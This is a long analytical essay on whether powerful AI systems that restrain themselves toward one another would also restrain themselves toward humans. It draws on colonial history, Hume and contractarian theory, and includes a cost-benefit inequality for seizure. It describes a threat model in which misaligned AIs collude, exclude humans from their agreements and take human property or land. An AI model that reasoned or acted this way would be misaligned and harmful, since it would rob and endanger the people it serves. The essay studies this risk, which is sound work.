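# Whether AI systems that restrain themselves toward each other would have reason to extend restraint to humans

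## Restraint among Europeans, conquest beyond Europe, and the comparison with AI

In a balance of power, several strong parties hold one another in check, so that none can take what it wants from the rest. Some people who think about the risks of artificial intelligence put their hopes in such a balance among AI systems. If many very capable systems exist at once, with different owners and goals, each will have rivals to fear, and the rules that let them live together might keep humans safe too. But such a balance protects humans only if its rules cover them. For some three centuries, European states worked out rules of mutual respect among themselves while they conquered much of the world beyond Europe. Some writers on AI expect powerful AI systems to do the same, keeping the peace with one another but not extending it to humans.

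*Restraint* means not seizing, killing or coercing when one could, whatever the motive. A state that spares a neighbour out of fear of its army shows restraint, and so does one that spares it on principle. *Superhuman AI* is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all the tasks that matter for wealth and power. *Misaligned AI* is AI whose goals differ from those that its makers, or humanity, would want. The worry that AI would rob people concerns systems that are both superhuman and misaligned, because a superhuman system that shared people's goals would have no reason to rob them, and a misaligned system weaker than people would be unable to. The worry also assumes several AI systems of comparable power, because with only one there would be no rules among the strong that could include or exclude humans.

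### Keene's two patterns of order

The international relations scholar Edward Keene (2002), in *Beyond the Anarchical Society*, argued that international order has always had two conflicting goals. One is to get people to tolerate different ways of life. The other is to spread one particular way of life, which its promoters call "civilization". A Protestant prince who practised toleration left a Catholic prince's subjects alone, while a colonial official with a civilizing mission set out to change how his subjects lived. Nobody can consistently pursue both goals with the same people. Nineteenth-century Europeans dealt with the contradiction by confining the civilizing project to the world beyond Europe, and their lawyers made "civilization" a standard that outside states had to meet. The term *dual order* refers to this combination of toleration among European states and "civilizing" rule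 elsewhere.

The two halves had different legal structures. Keene's chapter *Two patterns of order in modern world politics* (2002) describes how a system of equal and independent states, each supreme within its own borders, took shape inside Europe. In the colonies, Europeans divided sovereignty. A local ruler might keep his throne and his courts while a European company or crown controlled his trade and his dealings with other powers. Europeans also insisted on individual rights there, above all the right to property, so a private trader or settler could hold claims that a local ruler had to respect. *The colonising ethic and modern international society* (1998), Keene's doctoral thesis and the basis for the book, traces these ideas through Dutch administration in Indonesia and the westward expansion of the United States.

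The colonies had plenty of law, but the people who lived there came under a second set of rules, which the stronger side wrote and applied. Those rules gave property rights a prominent place, yet these people still lost their land. Legal scholars used divisible sovereignty to justify both Dutch indirect rule in South-East Asia and the dispossession of non-European peoples as the United States moved west. When writers apply the comparison to AI, being "left out" can therefore mean extermination, but it can also mean living under somebody else's law, with rights that last as long as the stronger party finds them convenient.

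Keene was correcting Hedley Bull, whose book *The Anarchical Society* (1977) described world politics as a society of sovereign states that recognize one another as equals, with no government above them. Bull credited the idea to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius and thought that the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, had put it into practice. Keene answered that Grotius thought sovereignty could be divided and gave rights to individuals as well as to rulers, which brings Grotius closer to the colonial systems than to Westphalia.

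The historian David Armitage (2004), in *The Fifty Years' Rift*, welcomed the correction but objected that Keene had not shown that anyone in the nineteenth or twentieth century invoked Grotius's early ideas about divided sovereignty to defend colonial rule. He also doubted that divided sovereignty describes what Europeans did in Latin America, Australia or much of Africa, although he added that undivided sovereignty describes it no better. These doubts concern the intellectual origins and legal form of colonial rule. They don't undermine the contrast between how Europeans treated one another and how they treated everyone else, which is all that the comparison with AI relies on.

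Armitage also connected restraint within Europe to conquest beyond it. In the nineteenth century, he argued, historians and political theorists came to ground the European system of states on a shared European "civilisation". This marked off a European legal sphere from the rest of the world, which made imperialism easier, if it did not actually encourage it. If that is right, the rules among the strong helped define who the outsiders were, as well as failing to protect them.

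Keene noted that the discriminatory thinking behind the dual order has broken down and that a single global order is now meant to apply to everyone, though people still disagree about what that order is for. Whether this is reassuring about AI depends on what ended the exclusion and whether the same thing could happen between humans and machines.

### How the comparison entered the AI debate

The comparison with AI began as a comment on an internet forum. In the first half of 2019, a post titled *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argued that AI systems will probably find it much easier than humans do to act together. Two of them might even merge into a single agent by combining their utility functions (formal descriptions of what each is trying to bring about). The post was partly a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, whose essay "Prefer Law To Values" had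 suggested that humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots applied the same law to themselves and to people. The post objected that systems that can merge do not need law to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the same law that protects humans.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in the comments that year with a series of historical analogies, and reposted them in June 2022 in the forum thread *Linkpost*. Kokotajlo wrote that a tiger that pounces on one hunter-gatherer must be baffled when the whole band attacks it. Hunter-gatherers who sack a village must be just as surprised when the neighbouring villages send professional soldiers after them. And the peoples whom Europeans colonized saw European states fight each other constantly, yet divide up Africa, Asia and South America more or less peacefully among themselves. Kokotajlo pointed to the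 Opium Wars, in the second of which Britain and France fought China side by side, and to the Boxer Rebellion, an anti-foreign uprising in China that the troops of eight powers put down together in 1900.

The comparison takes its name from a figure Kokotajlo imagined, "a Hansonian prophet" in a Native American tribe, who tells his people that the laws that keep the peace among European nations will benefit them as well. The prophet says they need only win recognition as a nation and make treaties with the newcomers, and the balance among the European powers will protect them. Kokotajlo wrote that such a prophet would have been "disastrously wrong", and that anyone who expects the same protection for humans among several AIs would be wrong too. In his view, the AIs will cut humans out of whatever deal they reach, much as European powers often did with their native allies. He thought this would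 happen even if the AIs had different architectures, goals and owners, had been told by people to compete, and were fighting one another in earnest.

Kokotajlo reposted the passage in response to a newer essay by Hanson, and compared it to a similar claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk. Yudkowsky held that if the world contained twenty superintelligences and humanity, the natural outcome would be for the superintelligences to cooperate with each other and not with humanity. His reason concerned what humans can verify about such systems, while Kokotajlo made a historical argument, much of which historians can check.

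### The comparison as an argument

The comparison is easier to test as a set of numbered steps:

1. Strong parties can keep rules of restraint among themselves.
2. Such rules need not cover outsiders.
3. Superhuman AIs would stand to humans as Europeans stood to the peoples they colonized.
4. So AIs that kept rules of restraint among themselves would leave humans outside them.

Rules among the strong can exclude the weak. This possibility is enough to refute the prophet, who inferred his people's safety from the mere existence of European law, but it does not show that AIs will exclude humans. The comparison supports that conclusion only if the likeness between AIs and Europeans extends to whatever made Europeans exclude others, whether that was greed, contempt, the weakness of the victims or something else.

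It is well established that strong parties can keep rules among themselves, though such restraint is not the same as peace. European states fought each other repeatedly, but they had a habit of treating one another as legitimate members of a system, with a right to exist and to govern at home, though there were many lapses. Conquerors may need even less cooperation than that. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the early sixteenth century who succeeded despite conflicts with their compatriots. Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico in defiance of his superiors. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him, he left 200 men to guard the captive Aztec emperor, marched to the coast, beat the newcomers and took the survivors into his army. Francisco Pizarro fought a civil war against fellow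 conquistadors in the middle of the conquest of Peru. Afonso de Albuquerque took the port of Malacca against the orders of a rival Portuguese commander.

Kokotajlo asked why no local ruler managed to play the invaders off against each other, as the invaders did with the locals. Kokotajlo guessed that part of the answer was the conquistadors' greater experience of this kind of diplomacy, and added that they "presumably were united in the ways that mattered", which does not explain why they were united. Kokotajlo is not a historian and wrote the essay without studying the cases in detail, though a later note reports that its main claims held up against three long histories. Because these conquests came more than a century before Westphalia, they are poor evidence about a settled code among states, but they are good evidence that quarrels among the strong do not by themselves protect the weak.

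The record shows just as plainly that such rules need not cover outsiders, and the same essay gives an example. At the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The allies had done roughly what the prophet recommends by making agreements with a European power and fighting at its side. The Spanish later took control of the whole region, violating the treaties they had signed.

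The main dispute is over whether AIs would relate to humans as Europeans did to the people they colonized. In the 2022 thread, Kokotajlo compared humans' prospects with the fate of horses. Someone replying to him, evidently Hanson, granted that AIs could become powerful but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against people. He pointed out that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not begin as members of a horse society, each serving a particular horse. The same objection applies to the colonial comparison. Europeans arrived in Mexico and Peru as strangers, with their own rulers and religion and a home to send the gold back to, whereas AI systems start out inside human institutions, doing work that people assign to them.

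Kokotajlo answered with a thought experiment about an island, Atlantis, at the technological level of ancient Greece. Cliffs surround it, so no army can land without permission. European explorers find the island in 1500, and since they cannot conquer it, they trade. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen, entrepreneurs and servants. Their religious laws forbid them to learn foreign languages or to understand how European technology works, though they may use it. By 1800 Europeans outnumber native Atlanteans 100 to 1 and run almost the entire economy, including research. Every European began in service on terms the Atlanteans chose, and the change was gradual. Kokotajlo thought it "super implausible" that the Atlanteans would still be in charge.

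The religious laws represent a disadvantage that humans may have and colonized peoples did not. Peoples who faced European conquest could in principle catch up by learning European science and methods, whereas humans could use what superhuman AIs invent but could not keep pace with them. This makes the story a fair reply to anyone who thinks humans are protected enough because AIs start out as their servants. The story does less to show that AIs would want to take over. Readers may expect the settlers on Atlantis to seize the island because of what Europeans wanted elsewhere, but an AI system's wants come from how its developers train it. Kokotajlo accepted that building the AIs gives humans "a huge advantage", but only if they solve alignment or limit what the systems can do. Otherwise, Kokotajlo argued, the AIs' goals will differ systematically from human goals, and ganging up on humans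 would be the obvious arrangement for the AIs to settle on, even if they agree about little else.

The assumption that there will be several comparable AIs is also open to dispute. Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), which started the exchange, described the machine learning systems of the day as fairly close in ability and improving gradually, which favours a world of many rivals. Yudkowsky expects progress to come in large jumps, and a large enough jump would leave one system far ahead of the rest. Kokotajlo suggested that rival AI factions might never appear, either because the systems are copies of one model or because developers train them so similarly that they end up with similar values. In either case, the European comparison would no longer apply, because humans would face a single bloc with no rival to restrain it, and their safety would depend on its goals.

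## When a stronger party has reason to hold back

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to resist human beings and asked how people should treat them. He then compared their position with that of the "Indians" whom Europeans had mistreated.

### Hume's powerless creatures

Hume used "justice" mainly to mean the rules that secure property and promises. He held that these rules exist and have authority because they are useful, and he argued for this by imagining conditions in which they would be useless. If nature supplied every want without labour, or if everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves, nobody would bother to distinguish one person's property from another's. In a shipwreck or a famine, people may take whatever keeps them alive, and a good man who falls among ruffians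 may arm himself with anybody's sword. Human life normally lies between these extremes, which is why people need justice.

Hume then imagined a species of creatures that lived among humans and could reason, but were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist, or make people feel their resentment under any provocation. He thought that "the laws of humanity", by which he meant something like kindness, would oblige people to give these creatures "gentle usage". But people would be under no "restraint of justice" toward them, and the creatures could keep their possessions only as long as their masters allowed it. Hume reasoned that using such a power never inconveniences its holder, so a rule limiting it would do the holder no good. He thought that useless rules of justice do not bind.

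The creatures' ability to reason makes no difference to this argument. They could understand and keep promises and still have no claim in justice, because nobody would lose anything by breaking a promise to them. Anyone who expects AI systems to respect human property because humans are rational agents needs a different theory from Hume's.

Hume thought that animals plainly stand in this position toward humans, though he left open how far animals can reason. On conquest, he wrote that the "great superiority" of Europeans over Indians "tempted us to imagine" the same gap between those two groups, and that Europeans threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. *Hume's Cultural Bigotry* (Qu, 2025) reports that scholars disagree about this sentence. Valls takes "tempted us to imagine" to imply that the Europeans were mistaken, while others read the sentence as an assertion that Indians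 were inferior. In a footnote to another essay, Hume wrote that he suspected Black people of being naturally inferior to whites. Both readings can be right, because Hume could take European superiority as a fact and still think that Europeans had only imagined a gap as wide as the one between people and animals.

The wording matters because the conquests are a poor example of what Hume described if the gap was smaller than Europeans believed. People who can fight back, or who have something to trade, are not Hume's powerless creatures, and a conqueror who judged them correctly might have found reasons for restraint. Part of the European advantage may also have been luck. Breban and Dellemotte, writing on Adam Smith's view of colonization, report that Smith attributed the fate of the conquered partly to an accident, the invention of firearms. Such an advantage can shrink as the weapons spread.

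With a superhuman AI, the gap might be real rather than imagined, and humans could not close it by copying a weapon. Humans would then resemble Hume's imaginary creatures more than any colonized people. The political philosopher Brian Barry similarly commented in 1989 that humans could fit Hume's description if they met a species with advanced technology.

In Hume's account, only kindness protects such creatures, and his own example shows it failing, since Europeans discarded humanity along with justice. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that kindness protects the weak poorly even where it survives. People feel for anyone who suffers, but they act mostly for those close to them. Helping is usually optional, so it makes the helper admirable without giving the sufferer a claim to help. Kindness also gives way when the interests of the weak and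 the strong conflict, and it lets the strong decide what is good for the weak. Zagorac uses an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which travellers with advanced technology find a planet facing ecological disaster. The inhabitants refuse to leave, so the travellers move them by force to a planet where they will live just as well. The travellers mean well and may save everyone, but they do not show restraint, because they use force.

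In Hume's other human example, the weaker party fares better. He wrote that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery and denied them property. Men acting together were strong enough to maintain this in any country, yet women were "commonly able to break the confederacy" and share in the rights of society through their social skill and charms. Hume's language is dated, but the mechanism only requires that women have enough influence with particular men to stop the men from acting as a bloc. Humans might have a similar opening with AI because, as Robin Hanson observed in his exchange with Kokotajlo, AI systems start out in the service of particular people. But the men Hume described wanted something from women that they could not easily get by force, and it is unclear what an AI would want from its user that it could not easily get that way.

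Hume also thought that the reach of justice grows over time. Rules begin inside a family and spread through a society of several families, but no further, because they would serve no purpose outside it. When separate societies begin to deal with one another "for mutual convenience and advantage", the rules extend to those dealings too. This is hopeful for outsiders, but since the rules extend only for mutual advantage, people with nothing to offer would still be excluded.

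### Agreements among people who need each other

Contractarians are the modern heirs of this part of Hume. They hold that moral rules get their authority from an agreement that self-interested people would have reason to make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, people are motivated to make one because others could prey on them and because everyone can gain from cooperation.

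David Gauthier developed the most influential version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He started from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by cheating while the other keeps the bargain, but both do worse if both cheat than if both keep it. He proposed that each party become the kind of agent that keeps its agreements with others of the same kind. If such agents can recognize one another, they can trust one another and collect gains that cheats miss. They bargain over the rules knowing their own talents and holdings, and settle on the terms that minimize the largest share of its possible gain that any party gives up. Gauthier also required that nobody enter the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off.

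This theory gives strong parties a reason to deal fairly with one another even if none of them cares about the others' welfare, which makes it a natural model for rules among AI systems with different goals. It protects the weak much less, because only those who can add to what cooperation produces, or at least disrupt it, count as parties. Gauthier excludes the proceeds of past plunder from the bargain but not differences in natural ability, which can be enough for one side to dominate the other. A contractarian of this kind considers it irrational to treat truly powerless people as equals, because doing so brings no advantage to those who do it.

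Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, traced Hume's exclusion of the weak from justice to a change in his thinking. His earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* had not mentioned equality of power as a condition of justice, and Baier argued that he added it because he was thinking about women, who lived under strict conventions of chastity that men might have devised for their own benefit. The powerless creatures in his example can obey, hand over their goods and resent their position, but they cannot make that resentment felt. Baier also objected that Hume seems to have assumed that rules don't protect those who have no part in making them, yet children make no laws and still have rights under adults' laws. She thought the most charitable reading was a weaker one, that the weak *cannot depend on* rules made by the strong to protect them.

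Other critics reject the whole approach because of who it leaves out. In *Beyond the social contract*, Martha Nussbaum (2004) objected that theories based on mutual advantage among rough equals push aside animals and people with cognitive impairments. She defends a capabilities approach, in which a person's dignity does not depend on economic contribution.

Brian Barry (1989) agreed that mutual advantage is not what makes something just, but he thought Hume had explained a great deal about how people behave. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, a section of his book *Theories of Justice*, he proposed reading Hume's conditions as an account of when moral constraints actually work. This reading explains why victors killed and enslaved the people they defeated, why European settlers virtually exterminated native peoples in North America and Australia, and why humans treat other animals as they do. Barry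 treated what could survive impartial appraisal as a separate question. He thought the suffering of bears was reason enough to condemn bear-baiting, even though bears can offer nothing in return for better treatment.

Justice may require a superhuman AI to respect human lives and property however helpless humans are, but we can't infer from this that it would. A misaligned AI could understand every step of the argument for impartial treatment and still have no goal that robbing people would frustrate. The AI's gain from robbing humans would not excuse the robbery, either. Human safety depends on the reasons the AI acts on, which include justice only if the AI cares about it.

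Some contractarians have tried to extend protection to the weak without giving up mutual advantage as the basis of morality. In one proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from the work of Andrew Cohen, the weak are protected because other parties demand it. Suppose that Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she also grants moral standing to his dog, Rosko. Jane then has duties to Rosko, although the dog can do nothing for her. AI systems that cared about humans could, in principle, make the same demand on humans' behalf when dealing with AI systems that did not. But Rosko's protection depends on Bob's affection and bargaining power, and Bob may drop the demand when it conflicts with something he wants more.

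The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has used game theory to show that a society based on mutual advantage can protect members who contribute nothing. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* accepts that such an example refutes the claim that this is impossible, but concedes that mutual advantage cannot guarantee the protection. The paper leaves the question of how likely the weak are to be protected to further research on the conditions that favour it. Humans facing superhuman AI would be in the same position, because an arrangement that protects them is conceivable but not guaranteed.

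Charles Mills and Carole Pateman, by contrast, used the contract to describe domination. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), Mills argued that white people had made a real agreement, sometimes explicit and often tacit, to enforce white supremacy. Pateman later wrote of a "settler contract" behind the taking of native peoples' land. These are bargains among the strong at everyone else's expense, the kind Kokotajlo expects AI systems to make. A contractarian can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, that such bargains are irrational if the excluded people could have reciprocated benefits. On this view, the excluders misjudged who was worth dealing with, much as Hume's Europeans did. The reply overstates the case if it implies that conquest never benefited the conquerors. It also assumes that the excluded people had something to offer in return, and humans may have nothing to offer superhuman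 AI.

### A condition for restraint

A single inequality can hold the various reasons for restraint. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and no substitute for the formal models of AI predation that economists have built. An agent that can seize what another party has will hold back if

s ≤ r + δb/(1−δ) + c + v

Here s is the gain from seizure, and r is the loss from overcoming resistance, including the risk of failure. b is the benefit per period of continued dealings, which seizure would end. δ is the weight on the future, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a benefit one period from now relative to the same benefit today. c is the loss from third parties' reaction, and v is the loss from acting against the agent's own values, which is high for an agent that hates to steal and zero for one that does not mind.

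The fraction δb/(1−δ) is the present value of receiving a benefit b in every future period. The next period's benefit is worth δb now, the one after that is worth δ²b, and so on without end. An agent that seizes gains s but loses r, c and v, as well as this stream of benefits. With δ = 0.9, the stream is worth nine times b. The table compares a peer with humanity, assuming each has something worth 100 to take.

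| | Against a peer | Against humans |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from seizure, s | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of resistance, r | 60 | 2 |
| Benefit of dealings per period, b | 10 | 0.1 |
| Value of future dealings, δb/(1−δ) | 90 | 0.9 |
| Right side before c and v | 150 | 2.9 |
| What c and v must supply | nothing | 97.1 |

An agent with no scruples and no fear of onlookers would still be better off restraining itself toward its peer, but not toward humans. Human resistance and trade supply 2.9 of the 100 needed to make restraint worthwhile, so the other 97.1 must come from third parties' reactions and the agent's own values. Without those, an agent with the same goals and patience would keep the peace with its peer and rob the humans, even if it had no particular hostility toward them.

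The peer is not entirely safe either. Its resistance reduces an attacker's gain by only 60, so its safety also depends on the prospect of future dealings. If the stronger party's δ fell below 0.8, future dealings would be worth less than 40 and the stronger party would gain by seizing, unless c or v made up the difference.

An AI might care about the distant future far more than any government does. This greater patience can protect humans when the thing to be seized is a fixed prize, such as a hoard of gold. With δ = 0.999, even a benefit of 0.1 per period adds up to 99.9. Together with resistance this makes 101.9, just enough to outweigh a gain of 100. But land and sources of energy yield something in every period, so patience raises their value too. An asset that yields 10 per period, starting at once, is worth 100 when δ is 0.9 and 10,000 when δ is 0.999. The humans' 101.9 is far too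 small to outweigh a gain of 10,000, while the peer's total rises to 10,050 and is still large enough.

The agent acts on its own estimates of these quantities, which is where Hume's remark about temptation applies. Take a conqueror who faces a peer but thinks he faces a helpless people, with r at 2 and b at 0.1. He expects to come out 97.1 ahead by attacking, but ends up 50 worse off than if he had held back. A better estimate would have given him a reason for restraint, but it would not help humans if they really were as weak as assumed in the second column.

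The value of b is also easy to overestimate, because it includes only what seizure would destroy. When people produce a great deal, b may still be small if the stronger party can force them to keep producing or can do the work itself. For example, a colony's labour could be valuable to its rulers even if they gained little from its goodwill.

The terms r and b together measure leverage, meaning what a weaker party can offer, withhold or threaten that changes a stronger party's choice. The colonial record shows how much leverage conquered peoples had and how far it protected them. The case that trade or resistance would keep humans safe depends on whether humans would have more or less leverage against superhuman AI than those peoples had against their conquerors.

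An AI strong enough to take what humans own might still have several reasons to hold back. Seizing human property might alarm other AIs, which would wonder whether they were next. AIs might also make agreements that count humans as parties, so that robbing humans would break a promise to the other AIs. Or an AI might treat the weak well in case something stronger is watching or will arrive later. Each of these reasons depends on someone powerful caring what happens to humans, or at least drawing conclusions from it.

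Only v could protect humans without help from anyone else. An agent that gave a weight of 98 to not robbing people would leave them alone even if no other AI objected. The size of v would depend on what AI systems come to want and on whether their wants resemble the interests that drove European empires. How current systems treat people and one another provides some early evidence.

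## What colonized peoples could offer, withhold and threaten

Conquered peoples usually kept some leverage after losing a war. They could work, pay taxes and keep order, or refuse to. They could also keep fighting, and the conqueror would lose soldiers and money. Sometimes a rival empire cared what happened to them. How much this protected them depended heavily on what the conqueror wanted.

### Labour and taxes

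By 1229 the Mongols had occupied much of northern China, but their ruler, Genghis Khan's son Ögedei, got little revenue from it. Mongol commanders and their local allies plundered the population for themselves while the khan's treasury was empty, as Sletneva describes in *Yelü Chucai's Movement in the Mongolian Court Described in Yuanshi* (2022). One faction at court argued that the Chinese were useless and that the Mongols should wipe them out and turn their fields into pasture.

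An adviser named Yelü Chucai replied that by taxing land, trade, liquor, salt, iron and mines, the government could collect 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 bolts of silk and 400,000 bushels of grain every year. Ögedei told him to try it. Yelü set up tax offices in ten districts and staffed them with men who had served the Jin, the dynasty the Mongols were still fighting. In 1231 he showed the khan the inventories. They matched his forecast, and Ögedei put him in charge of the central secretariat the same day.

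Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize and argues for giving AIs property rights, told this story to the interviewer Daniel Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* as evidence that conquerors seldom take everything. Yelü was a Khitan descended from the rulers of an earlier dynasty in northern China, not a Mongol nobleman as Assadi says, and he never appears in *The Secret History of the Mongols*, the thirteenth-century chronicle Assadi gives as his source. The Persian historians of the Mongols don't mention him either, according to *Sino-Mongol culture contacts in the XIII century* (de Rachewiltz, 1960). The story comes mainly from a funerary inscription of 1267, whose author had known Yelü and wrote to honour him. The orientalist Wilhelm Barthold suspected that Chinese historians had exaggerated Yelü's role, so the accounts of the speeches deserve less trust than those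 of the tax system.

If the story is roughly true, being taxable saved a great many lives but did not protect people's property. Yelü asked the Mongols to take Chinese wealth a little at a time, not to leave it alone, and de Rachewiltz concluded that the reforms made exploitation more efficient without changing the Mongols' basic attitude to their subjects. The annual silver quota rose from 10,000 ingots in 1230 to 22,000 after further conquests, and then to 44,000 when a merchant bid for the right to collect the taxes. Yelü argued against the last increase and lost. Sletneva notes that some land was still turned into pasture.

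Taxpayers could also run away. By about 1238, four or five in every ten of the 1,040,000 registered households had fled, while the government kept demanding the same total from those who stayed. The flight reduced the state's revenue, and Yelü had 350,000 of the missing households removed from the register, which eased the burden on the rest.

Fighting back could make things worse. Mongol law prescribed death for enemies who had shot even one arrow after a demand to surrender. When Kaifeng, the Jin capital, was about to fall after a long siege, the general Subutai asked permission to kill everyone inside. Yelü argued that land was no use without people, but Ögedei remained undecided. Yelü then pointed out that the best armourers, bowmakers and goldsmiths were in the city, and that the army would gain nothing from the siege if it killed them. Ögedei spared everyone except the Jin ruling clan.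 Resistance had endangered the city's people, because a massacre there would have encouraged the next city to surrender sooner, but the craftsmen's skills saved them.

Local rulers could also offer cheap government. Under *indirect rule*, a form of the divided sovereignty that Keene described, they collected taxes and settled disputes on the empire's behalf. Britain ruled much of India this way. Around 1900, the elite Indian Civil Service had only about a thousand officers for a population of nearly 300 million, and more than 500 princes governed some two-fifths of the subcontinent.

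British policy toward India's princes changed with the princes' usefulness. In the decade before 1857, the governor-general Lord Dalhousie annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir. That year a large part of the Indian army mutinied and much of northern India rose in revolt. Most princes stayed loyal or kept out of it, and Dalhousie's successor, Lord Canning, called the loyal states breakwaters to the storm. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights, and the British gave up Dalhousie's policy. The princes had no better claim to their thrones than before, but the British had learned how dangerous it might be to rule without them.

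Assadi observes in *The case for AI property rights* that some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The ruler of Hyderabad was one of them, and he lost his state when the army of independent India marched in. His position had depended on an arrangement with the British, who had left about a year earlier.

Spain made similar bargains in Mexico. Hernán Cortés granted the town of Tacuba and its tribute to a daughter of the emperor Moctezuma, and other descendants of Moctezuma joined the Spanish nobility. Tlaxcala, the city-state that had supplied many of Cortés's allies, kept its own government and much of its land. Ordinary people in central Mexico owed tribute and labour to Spanish grantees, and over the sixteenth century their numbers fell by well over half, mostly from disease. Indigenous nobles' privileges depended on delivering that tribute and labour, so a bargain that protected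 the nobles could leave everyone below them without protection.

### Land without labour

Settlers who meant to work the land themselves, or who brought their own workers, had much less use for the people already living on it. The historian Patrick Wolfe called the result a "logic of elimination" in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006). In his account, settler colonialism dissolves native societies and builds a new one on the land it has taken. Settlers come to stay, so the earlier inhabitants remain an obstacle for as long as they exist as a separate people with a claim to the land. Wolfe distinguished this from genocide. Elimination can mean mass killing, but it can also mean removing native people or absorbing them into settler society until nobody is left to press the claim.

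Wolfe supported the idea with a comparison from the United States. American slaveholders profited from having more slaves, so the law made the child of an enslaved woman a slave whoever the father was, and later custom counted anyone with a Black ancestor as Black. Native Americans, by contrast, were an obstacle to landowners, and white ancestry made a person count as less Indian and weakened their claim to land. The difference is better explained by what white Americans wanted from each group than by prejudice alone, since they despised both.

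Tasmania, the large island south of the Australian mainland, is the most common example in the AI debate. Nobody counted its people before the British settled there in 1803. *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Byard and Maxwell-Stewart, 2024) works backwards from the number of survivors, using assumptions about disease, falling birth rates and lost sources of food. Its models give an original population of between 3,848 and 12,106, depending most on the assumed prevalence of scabies. At least 311 Aboriginal Tasmanians were still alive in January 1831.

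The Tasmanians burned the land regularly to keep it open for game, and the resulting grassland suited sheep and was easy to plough. The British crown granted it to free settlers and supplied them with cheap convict labour. About 73,500 convicts reached the colony in its first fifty years. The settlers could therefore profit from the Tasmanians' past work without needing any more of it. In terms of the condition for restraint, the settlers' benefit from continued dealings was close to zero.

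Even a small population could make resistance expensive for colonizers, as Aboriginal people did in Tasmania. The National Museum of Australia's *The Black Line* dates the start of open war there to about 1824. Small Aboriginal bands raided farms and huts for food and killed settlers, and the lieutenant-governor, George Arthur, declared martial law in 1828. In October 1830 he sent more than 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts, about a tenth of the colonial population, to sweep the settled districts in a moving line. The operation cost over £30,000, roughly half the colony's revenue that year, and the men captured two people and killed two. The authorities had guessed from the damage that they might face a few thousand opponents, when probably fewer than 300 remained in those districts.

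About 200 colonists died in the war, and settlers killed perhaps 800 Tasmanians, though disease and hunger probably killed more. The Tasmanians had great power to hurt for so few people. This did not win them their land, because the colonists could stop fighting only by giving up the pastures, but it did push the government toward persuasion. George Augustus Robinson, whom Arthur had appointed as a conciliator, learned some of the local languages, travelled with Tasmanian intermediaries and talked most of the survivors into surrendering. The government moved them to Wybalenna, a settlement on Flinders Island. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart count 161 deaths there from 1832 to 1841, and only seven births of children who lived to their first birthday. By 1847 about 40 people remained.

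In the interview with Filan, Assadi tentatively called the place of exile Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, and described the Tasmanians as "basically extinct", but mentioned one community descended from women whom seal hunters had taken to the islands. In the 2021 census, the Australian Bureau of Statistics counted 30,186 people in Tasmania who identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, though not all of them have Tasmanian ancestors. Michael Mansell, who chairs the Aboriginal Land Council of Tasmania, told The Examiner that poor white people in search of an identity account for the figure's rapid growth. The Tasmanians certainly have living descendants, though people disagree about how many.

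Assadi makes a mistake that matters more to the argument about Tasmania, the case he or she regards as the most plausible one in which taking everything was rational. The paper says that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. Their bands had leaders, whom colonists knew by name, and Robinson did negotiate with them. Assadi also stresses the enormous gap in technology, which was real, and the lack of a shared property system. As for shared law, Arthur issued a picture proclamation in 1830 that showed a white man and a Black man hanging for the same crime. In practice the courts hanged Tasmanians for killing settlers and seldom punished settlers properly for killing Tasmanians. The colonists could have made a deal and had a legal system in which to make it, but they had little reason to offer one because they wanted nearly all the good land.

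### Numbers and resistance

Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, shows how little labour can protect the people who perform it. In 1789, about half a million enslaved people there grew some two-fifths of Europe's sugar and more than half of its coffee. Few workers were more valuable to Europeans, but planters could force them to work and buy replacements from slave ships when they died, so the planters had little need of their goodwill or even their survival. By contrast, a northern Chinese taxpayer who ran away cost the Mongols revenue that they could not easily replace.

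The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue's northern plain revolted in August 1791. Two years later Spain and Britain, both at war with France, invaded the colony. The French commissioners there needed soldiers and abolished slavery to get them, and the government in Paris confirmed the decision in 1794. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who had been fighting for Spain, then changed sides and became the colony's leading general. Britain withdrew in 1798 after losing well over 10,000 men, mostly to yellow fever.

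Peace in Europe removed part of this protection by opening the sea to French ships. Napoleon Bonaparte sent an army in the winter of 1801–02 to retake control, and more than 30,000 soldiers followed over the next two years. The French tricked and captured Toussaint, then shipped him to a prison in France. When news came that the French were restoring slavery in Guadeloupe, Black officers who had gone over to the French rebelled again. Yellow fever killed most of the expedition, and a new war with Britain cut off the rest. The French surrendered in November 1803, and Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804. The wars had probably killed well over 100,000 of its people.

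Victory ended slavery in Haiti for good, but it didn't bring equal treatment. In 1825 a French squadron arrived to demand 150 million francs as compensation to former colonists for their losses, including slaves. France could now threaten Haiti from the sea without landing an army and exposing it to mosquito-borne disease. Haiti agreed to pay in return for recognition of its independence. France later reduced the sum, but the debt burdened the country for generations.

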